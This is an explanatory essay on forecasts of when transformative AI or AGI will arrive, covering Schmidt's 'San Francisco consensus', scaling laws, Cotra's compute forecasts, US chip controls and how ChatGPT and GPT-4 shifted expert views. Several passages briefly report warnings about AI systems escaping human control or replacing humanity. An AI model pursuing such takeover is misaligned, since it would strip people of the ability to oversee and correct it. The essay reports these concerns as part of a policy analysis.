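# What decision-makers believe about AI timelines, and the San Francisco view that transformative AI is near

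## What the disagreement over AI timelines is about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Strictly, it is a set of probabilities for different dates, but people usually give only the year by which they think the probability reaches 50%. People who know the technology well disagree about these dates by decades. The San Francisco view, held by many people at the leading AI companies in and around the city, is that AI will probably transform the economy and the balance of power between states within a few years. The gradualist view is that AI's large effects will take decades to arrive, because firms and governments adopt new technology slowly and real-world constraints limit how fast change can happen.

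Governments have to act on one of these beliefs or a mixture of them. A government that expects a transformation by 2030 has reason to guard its laboratories, deny advanced chips to rivals and build power stations immediately, while one that expects AI to spread slowly has more reason to train workers and get existing systems into hospitals and small firms. In Washington, the near-term view gained support until January 2025, lost support over the following months and returned in 2026.

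### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary enough to move a forecast by years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" was probably three to five years away (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also gave three to five years in a talk, but for AGI "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician" (Music Business Worldwide, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*). A program could do most office work competently and still fall far short of the best living physicist, so two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be forecasting different systems.

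Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its internal design. Wladawsky-Berger notes that policy circles like the term because AI could have such an effect without reaching human-level cognition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on the economics of transformative AI, adds that the change could come much faster than the industrial revolution did. If speed is part of the definition, a transformation that takes fifty years does not count as transformative AI, though it would under the plainer usage, which specifies only the size of the effect.

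Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. Fortune (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a much more demanding one from Schmidt, "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans". *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) reports that Schmidt also described a sort of test to a Paris audience: a superintelligence could prove something that people know to be true, using a proof that humans could not understand, even all together.

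### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about AI timelines usually mix three questions: when a given capability will exist, how fast AI will improve from there, and how fast society will absorb it.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after reaching human level. A takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months, and slow if that takes many years. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky defended the possibility of a sudden leap by a single system, while Hanson expected slower growth spread over many systems.

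The case for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Schmidt described the Bay Area's version of this argument in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. A company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an agent that can do their work, then runs as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million, and progress that was already steep gets steeper. The limit on electricity is the most obvious weakness in this argument. In the same conversation, Schmidt cited his own testimony about an estimated American power shortage of 92 gigawatts between now and 2030, roughly the output of sixty nuclear plants, and put the cost of a gigawatt of data centres at about $50 billion. Given those figures, someone who accepts AGI in 2029 can still expect the takeoff to last years.

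Takeoff speed matters a great deal to rival states. According to Sadki, Schmidt worries that gains compound for whoever leads, so the country behind may conclude it will never catch up. Music Business Worldwide reports that he suggested the trailing country might even start a war first. Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give one state or company lasting dominance over all its rivals. Such a lead is much harder to obtain in a slow takeoff, because a rival a year behind has time to respond.

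Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, households and governments, and its pace depends on more than what the technology can do. A health minister might expect AI to diagnose better than most specialists by 2029 and, without contradiction, expect most patients in 2045 to still be waiting for a doctor's signature. Regulators have to approve the system, courts have to decide who pays for its mistakes, and hospitals have to replace their records software. The argument that AI is a "normal technology" relies heavily on slow diffusion, so a person can accept much of it and still expect very capable machines soon.

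Schmidt comes close to this combination. In March 2026 he said that people in San Francisco expected superintelligence within two to three years. In the same session he said the world was "10 or 15% into the impacts", with hardware moving more slowly than software and robots more slowly than purely digital systems. The reverse combination is also coherent, since someone who thinks AGI is forty years away can still expect serious disruption from the reasoning systems that companies already sell.

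### A timeline as a spread of probabilities

Suppose a defence official and a transport official are asked at the end of 2026 when AGI will exist. The defence official gives a 10% chance that it will exist by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. The transport official gives 10% by the end of 2035 and 50% by the end of 2060. Newspapers would report their views as "2035" and "2060", which leaves out most of what a planner needs.

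Suppose their government now begins a ten-year programme to recruit and train several thousand tax inspectors. The defence official thinks AGI is slightly more likely than not to exist before the programme ends, and gives it a one-in-ten chance of existing within the first two years. She should want early stages that are useful on their own, a serious review in 2028, and no contract that makes sense only if the inspectors' work is unchanged in 2036. She should also want the programme to work without AGI, because she thinks it nearly as likely that AGI won't exist by then.

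By the transport official's numbers, the chance by the end of 2036 is about 12%, if the 40 percentage points between 2035 and 2060 are spread evenly. He can build the programme around human inspectors. But governments keep reserves against less likely events, so he too has reason to pay for a contingency plan, although the label "sceptic" would suggest otherwise.

A timeline should lengthen as years pass without AGI. If 2028 ends without AGI and the defence official has learned nothing else, her probability for 2035 falls from 50% to 44%, because 40 of her remaining 90 percentage points fall between 2029 and 2035. Her median moves past 2035 although she has made no mistake. Waiting also settles the disagreement slowly. Somebody who trusted both officials equally in 2026 and reaches the end of 2035 without AGI should favour the transport official by only nine to five. If AGI had arrived by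 then, the odds would favour the defence official by five to one.

Disagreements about AI timelines can be smaller than they seem. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who differ on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Patel had planned a debate, but both men thought the gap was not very large and that a plan was needed at either probability. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Reporting only that date would make him sound far less worried than he is, because it leaves out the roughly 20% chance he gives to upheaval within about two years.

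### Schmidt's "San Francisco consensus"

The best-known name for the near-term outlook, the "San Francisco consensus", comes from a talk Schmidt gave in April 2025 at a summit on AI and biotechnology. The summit was held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington organisation on technology and national security that he chairs, and SCSP released the talk as *Episode 75* (2025). According to a transcript extract, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within one year, and that AGI would follow within three to five years and superintelligence within six, "just based on scaling". He called this the San Francisco consensus because, he said, everyone who believed it was in San Francisco.

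Schmidt has since restated the dates several times, including in an essay for the Digitalist Papers, *The San Francisco Consensus*, and at a Harvard forum covered by The Harvard Crimson in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He has not always applied them to the same development.

| Occasion | Event | Stated interval | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
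| April 2025, SCSP summit | AGI | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| April 2025, SCSP summit | Superintelligence | within 6 years | by 2031 | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| July 2025, Paris | "The entire world will change" | 2 to 6 years, average 3 | 2027–2031 | Sadki |
| 1 December 2025, Harvard | AI that learns on its own | within 4 years | by 2029 | The Harvard Crimson |
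| December 2025, essay | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 years | 2027–2030 | Wladawsky-Berger |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 | The Singju Post |

For superintelligence alone, the latest date moved from 2031 to 2029 in eleven months. These dates reflect the well-connected Schmidt's impression of what his acquaintances believe, and he took no poll. In Paris he said that the agreement was real but "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true", and that he himself expected superintelligence within a decade. The organisers' summary, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, likewise gives the builders' estimate for a transformed world as three years and Schmidt's as about six.

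Schmidt's use of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted. In April 2025 he applied the term to research groups whose computers wrote 10 to 20% of their code. In December he said that it was "not true today", and in March 2026 that it was not happening yet. In the later remarks he meant a system that improves itself without people directing the work, so he was not saying that the process had started and then stopped. Judging by his later remarks, his one-year forecast about programmers came much closer to being right about what the machines could do than about the replacement of workers. By March 2026 he could think of nothing he had once done as a programmer that the machines could not do, but he still described people directing the systems and thought the best of those people would become more valuable.

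In the December essay, Schmidt defines the phrase by three beliefs that he says most leaders of AI development hold. They believe in scaling laws, the idea that ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress. They expect superintelligence within two to five years. And they think transformative AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. The two-to-five-year estimate depends heavily on scaling, and would have little support if larger models stopped improving and no other method took over. In March 2026 Schmidt said he kept asking friends when the curve would flatten. He said it had to eventually, but nobody had seen it happen yet.

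A person can accept the other two premises without the one about benefits. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2029 and dread it, as many people in the same circles seem to, at least to some degree. Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*, an attendee's account of an AI gathering, describes participants who were thrilled, awed and deeply worried, and who broadly agreed that progress would accelerate. The San Francisco view is about when transformative AI will arrive, and people who hold it may be frightened or hopeful. "San Francisco school" is a looser label for the same outlook.

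In his essay, Schmidt also compares this agreement with the post-war Keynesian consensus and the neoliberal Washington consensus, both of which, he says, mixed observable truth with ideological commitment. He recalls how badly Silicon Valley misjudged the social effects of the internet. Some leading thinkers in Silicon Valley doubt that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will lead to AGI at all. He finds Europeans more sceptical about the pace and effects of AI, and China more interested in its practical uses.

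### Whose beliefs count, and how they show

The decision-makers here are elected leaders, the officials who write and enforce policy, the advisers who brief them, and the heads of the companies that build the systems. Advisers are included because they often carry beliefs from one place to another. Schmidt led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* argues that there is an "excellent case" for ranking him as the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early century. That is a large claim, but Schmidt clearly has access to policymakers. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, found technology executives and defence officials crowding an SCSP event in Washington two months after the April talk.

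Public statements are only one kind of evidence of what such people believe, and company heads may also want to raise money or influence rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that powerful AI was two to three years away. In a later essay, he called for collective action and worried that early policy steps were at least a year behind the technology. His co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at an IMF meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid change. Introducing the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that the early stages of the singularity (a period of AI-driven change too fast to foresee) were evident, and acknowledged that he was both narrating events and helping to cause them. Both men may well believe everything they said, but their statements would be useful to their company even if they didn't.

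Private beliefs are harder to determine. Leaked messages, memoirs, anonymous surveys and personal bets reveal some of them, usually late. Actions are easier to observe, but they are easy to misread because different beliefs can lead to the same action. According to Schmidt, most executives in the industry say that it is building too many data centres and will have overcapacity in two or three years, but each says the losses will fall on someone else. They keep spending, which could reflect a belief that AGI is imminent, a bet on beating competitors, or a fear of being the one who stopped. Similarly, a government may restrict chip sales to a rival because it expects AGI soon, because it worries about ordinary military uses, or because it wants leverage in a trade dispute.

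## From a distant prospect to a reason for chip controls, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its technology committee agreed with private-sector experts that "General AI", its term for AGI, "will not be achieved for at least decades". In a footnote, though, it said expert predictions ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The committee also noted that the field had been too optimistic before. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

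The committee thought the date was distant because researchers had built separate programs for separate problems, such as playing games or labelling photographs, and decades of attempts to widen such programs into general ones had made little headway. It also thought the date hardly mattered yet. Fears about superintelligence, it said, "should have little impact on current policy", because a government that shared them should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term as one that did not. It wanted both governments to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for long-term research.

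The fears were already decades old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for recursive self-improvement and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in a 1993 paper for NASA. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Vinge added a social cause to the technical ones: people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a much wider elite audience. The 2016 committee answered that explosive growth might not be possible, and that machine intelligence could keep improving gradually even after it passed the human level.

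### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, at a tournament in China. Two months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

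Many Western accounts join these events into a single story, in which AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that set off a national effort in American science. The Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee tells it this way in a text on the Asia Society website, and a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center starts the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat. The testimony closest to the drafting of the plan comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. According to Quartz, they told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role in the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) cites the *Times*'s reporting for their use of the phrase "Sputnik moment".

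The dates only partly fit this story. Ding lists the Chinese plans that came before the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Ministries released a robotics plan in April 2016, probably too soon after Lee Sedol's defeat for the match to have prompted it. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced fifteen scientific megaprojects that did not include AI. It added AI in February 2017, so if AlphaGo changed minds, it seems to have done so slowly. Ke Jie's defeat came about six weeks before the State Council finished its text on 8 July, and officials had presumably settled most of it by the time he lost.

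The Obama administration published its AI reports between July 2016 and February 2017. A press article on the website of CNAS (2018), a Washington defence think tank, called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to them. Ding also found evidence that China used American strategy as a reference point. The American officials who thought general AI was decades away may therefore have helped prompt the Chinese programme that later alarmed their successors.

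China also had domestic reasons for a national AI effort. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued for one on the basis of China's social needs and the growth of its data. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, described the resulting plan as the product of central planning and "not a moonshot". They thought the science ministry was trying to stay relevant and the government was worried about an ageing population and the cost of healthcare.

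AlphaGo probably sped up and enlarged an effort that had already begun. There is much less reason to think it convinced Chinese officials that AGI was near. A program that could play only Go was poor evidence of that, and the State Council set its numerical targets in industrial output. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces Beijing's interest in AGI to the 2017 plan, which treated "generalizable" intelligence as a subject for research. That doesn't show that officials expected AGI soon, because a government can fund research on something it expects to take fifty years.

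### Washington discovers a race

In February 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*, reported that Schmidt had doubted machine learning would scale or ever generalise beyond specialised tasks. A 2012 Google experiment, in which a network running on thousands of processors learned to recognise cats in images from YouTube, changed his mind. He still thought general AI was decades away, but eight years later he was reporting an industry view that it would arrive in three to five years.

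By November 2017 he was warning that the era of unchallenged American supremacy in technology was over. CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) recounts the warning and adds that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the Chinese plan. It wrongly gives 2025 as the year by which China meant to lead the world in AI. The State Council's target for that was 2030, and its goal for 2025 covered only some technologies.

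American companies soon began citing the rivalry to argue against regulation and for government funding. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. It also relays a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China did have a new AI megaproject that year, so Altman may have been exaggerating something real. China's published plans describe a broad industrial programme and nothing like a sprint to AGI, though a secret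 one would be hard to disprove.

None of this required anyone in Washington to expect AGI soon. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) notes that in the 2010s, AI researchers' median estimate for AGI was still in the second half of the century.

### How computing power became a date

The 2016 committee saw no way to get from narrow programs to general ones. In 2020 a growing number of researchers thought they could do it by making a single kind of model much larger.

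Their first piece of evidence was a set of measurements. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next word in a text and recorded each model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the predictions are. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training text or the computing power. For computing power, used as efficiently as possible, the relation was roughly

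L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the number of calculations used in training, usually called compute. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times more. Those are steeply diminishing returns, but they were predictable, and some of the trends held across more than seven factors of ten. A company could run small, cheap experiments and estimate what an enormous one would achieve.

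OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and its loss was close to the trend. More surprisingly, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic when given a few examples in its instructions, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. It almost never failed at adding two-digit numbers, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. Though unreliable, the model plainly weakened the committee's argument that each task needed its own method.

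In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the exact law, finding that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used a similar amount of compute. The basic pattern still held, and Korinek considers it central to the leading laboratories' strategies for reaching AGI.

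A curve for word prediction doesn't show when AGI will arrive. In a long draft report in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI would. She first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of that year. Nobody knew, so she used "biological anchors", quantities from nature that might indicate the scale. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to roughly 10^24 over the first thirty years of life (about 10^9 seconds). At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41. She gave most weight to anchors between the two, chiefly estimates of the compute needed to train an artificial network comparable to the brain.

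Next she projected what the largest AI project could afford. Transformative AI comes within reach in the first year t for which

S(t) × E(t) × A(t) ≥ C

S is the money spent on the largest training run, E is the number of operations a dollar buys, A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, and C is the compute required with 2020 methods. Her estimate of C was a wide probability distribution, so her forecast of the date was too, with a median of about 2050.

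The answer depends heavily on C. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling. At the post-2025 rates, affordable compute grows about tenfold every two and a half years. A thousandfold error in C therefore moves the date by seven or eight years, and the gap between her lowest and highest anchors amounts to more than forty years. Faster growth makes these differences smaller. Korinek's figures for recent years, which combine more compute with better algorithms, come to about tenfold every year. At that rate, the gap between the anchors amounts to seventeen years.

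GPT-3 shows that the lowest anchor, the compute in a human upbringing, is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, within a factor of four of that anchor, and the model was nowhere near transformative. Cotra had given the anchor little weight.

In August 2022 she published an update with a median of about 2040, a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. Some of the ten-year change in her median came from evidence, including faster progress than she had expected in some areas. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. Some of the change came from forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could automate much of AI research, which could then produce the remaining capabilities.

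The weakest step in the argument is the estimate of C. Kaplan's group measured how compute improves word prediction, but no comparable law connects word prediction to running a laboratory or a ministry. The anchors fill this gap with an analogy between brains and computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the two use their operations so differently that the total for one reveals almost nothing about the total for the other, and that earlier forecasters had failed with the same method. This is a good objection to the date, but it doesn't support the gradualists. If the brain is a bad guide, the true requirement could be far lower than Cotra thought, and Yudkowsky suspected that her median was too late.

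An official could ignore the date and still conclude from the measurements that if more compute reliably yields better AI, a state that controls the supply of advanced chips can slow its rivals down.

### The commission, the speech and the rule

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as its chairman. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. According to Transformer, the commission's main requests were more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The commission also proposed the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics.

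Eighteen months later the White House decided such a goal was too modest. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This gave Washington a reason to hold China at its current level instead of letting it buy better chips as American ones improved, as the old approach allowed.

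The Commerce Department issued the rule on 7 October. American companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. American citizens also needed one to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. A chip came under the main restriction if it was very fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which could do the same arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. These sales remained legal until Washington tightened the rule a year later.

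The department gave military and human rights reasons and did not mention AGI. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, monitor its own citizens, and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

Transformer nevertheless reports that concern about AGI, and about the irreversible dominance it might give whoever had it first, partly drove Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Its evidence for the October rule is mostly the backgrounds of the officials involved. It cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to a few officials with overlapping careers at a Georgetown University research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. The others were Tarun Chhabra and Ben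 Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her forecasts, funded the Georgetown centre and is Transformer's main funder. The officials could easily have picked up ideas about scaling through these connections, but their careers don't show when they expected AGI to arrive, and a person can study existential risk while expecting AGI to be far off.

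Transformer's own chronology also weakens the case. It says key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came almost eight weeks after the rule. The article also wrongly lists model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system) among the things restricted in October 2022. The US first controlled those in January 2025.

The technical threshold is somewhat better evidence. Fast links matter most when joining thousands of chips into one machine, as companies do to train the largest models. The drafters evidently understood that large-scale computing was valuable and chose to deny it to China. But nuclear weapons designers also want such machines, so the threshold fits the official reasons too.

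A belief in the importance of compute therefore probably shaped the controls. An expectation of AGI within a decade or so may also have influenced some of the people who wrote them, though the evidence for this is weak. The 2016 committee had said that believers and sceptics should want almost the same policies, and chip controls could appeal to both. An official who expected AGI by 2035 could have supported the whole rule, and so could one who was thinking only about Chinese missiles and surveillance.

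## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed minds, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, soon after Washington's chip rule. It had 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Mannie (2023). In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the "godfathers" of modern AI, then said publicly that they expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, was not persuaded. By the autumn the British prime minister was giving speeches about losing control of superintelligent machines.

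### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. "Now I think it might be 20 years or less," he said, according to the University of Toronto's summary of the interview, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). In early May he announced that he had left Google. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were already very close to doing so.

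Hinton's reasons concerned how digital systems learn. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and one trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any person, which suggested to him that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He also said that many copies of a model can run at once and share what each one learns. "People can't do that," he told a conference, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

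The point about copies is hard to dispute. The point about knowledge is weaker, because developers train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a model that knows more facts may still learn less from each page. Neither point implies a date. Hinton later gave a television interview, and Marcus complained in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that the programme had made almost no effort to press him on his claims.

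In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. By August 2023 he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed that it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought current methods lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would close the remaining gap.

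Neither man had fully adopted the San Francisco view. Bengio's range was 2028 to 2043, and Hinton's "20 years or less" was also broad. Hinton kept changing his estimate, and in April 2025 he gave 4 to 19 years for superintelligence, with a good chance of ten or less, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*.

### New evidence and new attention

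ChatGPT could do little that specialists had not already seen. OpenAI made it by further training a model it had finished early in 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The chat window, the training for conversation and the free access were new, and ministers and senators could now type in their own questions.

GPT-4 was new evidence for specialists too. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the model behind ChatGPT scored around the bottom 10%. Later research disputed the top 10% figure, but the improvement was large.

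Bengio changed his mind partly because of new evidence and partly because he began paying attention to an argument he already knew. He thought that OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental in GPT-4's design, and had mainly used more computing power and longer training or better data. GPT-4's improvement was therefore real evidence for someone who doubted that scale could produce reasoning. Bengio had also read a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI, and had understood the argument without changing course. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT made Russell's argument much harder to ignore, though no more valid. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to the chatbot and took all winter and much of the spring to begin adjusting.

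Most officials had less information than Bengio. Those who had never used a language model could reasonably learn from a capability that was new to them, even if it had existed for some time. It was less reasonable for them to assume that the capability was as recent as the news coverage.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after GPT-4's release. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not ask anyone to halt AI research in general or withdraw existing products. More than 27,000 people, including Bengio, had signed by early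 May. Hinton thought a halt might be rational but was unlikely, because companies and countries were competing.

The letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and also about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They cited GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They didn't say when more capable AI would arrive, but a demand for an immediate pause makes most sense if the next few models could be dangerous.

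In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that the world should give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several Chinese academics and the American congressman Ted Lieu. It gives no date or probability, so someone who expected AGI in 2080 could have signed it.

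The center wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in politics because a minister who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. After the statement, she could point to the people building the technology who had signed it, and she knew her colleagues had seen the same names. Some of the people who seemed to change their minds in 2023 had therefore probably been worried already and now felt safe saying so.

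A signature may also be weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than it seems. In November, Lieu told a reporter he wasn't sure AI posed threats on the scale campaigners described.

### How far a release should move a belief

Imagine an official who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She then sees a release that she judges twice as likely to happen if AI is near as if it is not. To update, she converts her probability into odds and multiplies by two:

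0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

0.25 × 2 = 0.5

0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

Suppose the next big model disappoints, a result half as likely if AI is near as if it isn't. Her odds fall back to 0.25 and her belief to 20%. She is right to change her mind twice and end where she began, because the two pieces of evidence are equally strong and point in opposite directions.

An official who went from 20% to 60% on the same release would be treating it as six times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. If he then updated properly on the disappointment, he would end at 43%, more than double his original estimate, even though the release and the disappointment together favour neither side.

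Counting the same evidence repeatedly is a subtler mistake. Someone who started at 20% and doubled the odds for each of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement would reach 80%. But many of the signatories were themselves reacting to GPT-4. Their testimony adds some evidence, because Hinton can judge a language model better than a minister can, but not enough to justify three more doublings.

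Quiet periods are evidence too. If the chance of an impressive release in a given year is 60% when AI is near and 30% when it is not, a year without one should lower the official's estimate of the probability that AI is near from 20% to 12.5%. Quiet years don't make headlines, so officials who revise their views only in response to news will tend to raise their estimates over time. The same check applies to the releases that revived the near-term view in Washington in 2026.

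Specialists who already knew the model behind ChatGPT had little reason to change their timelines when it was released, since a public version was likely whether AGI was near or far. They could learn more from GPT-4. In surveys, AI researchers gave earlier dates after the two releases than before.

### London: from adoption to frontier risk

In March 2023 the British government still presented AI mainly as a source of growth. In the foreword to its AI white paper, it linked AI to better public services and to the UK's goal of becoming a science and technology superpower by 2030. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

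The UK government's new AI taskforce shifted towards safety as the debate about AI changed. Ministers had set aside £100 million for it to help the country adopt safe AI, according to a statement to Parliament. In June 2023 they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it and made safety research central to its work. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its role in testing the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), its first progress report, argues that if AI approaches human skill at writing software, it could make cyberattacks worse, and if it gets better at modelling biology, it could increase biological threats. This argument goes beyond present harms, but it doesn't depend on AGI or on any date.

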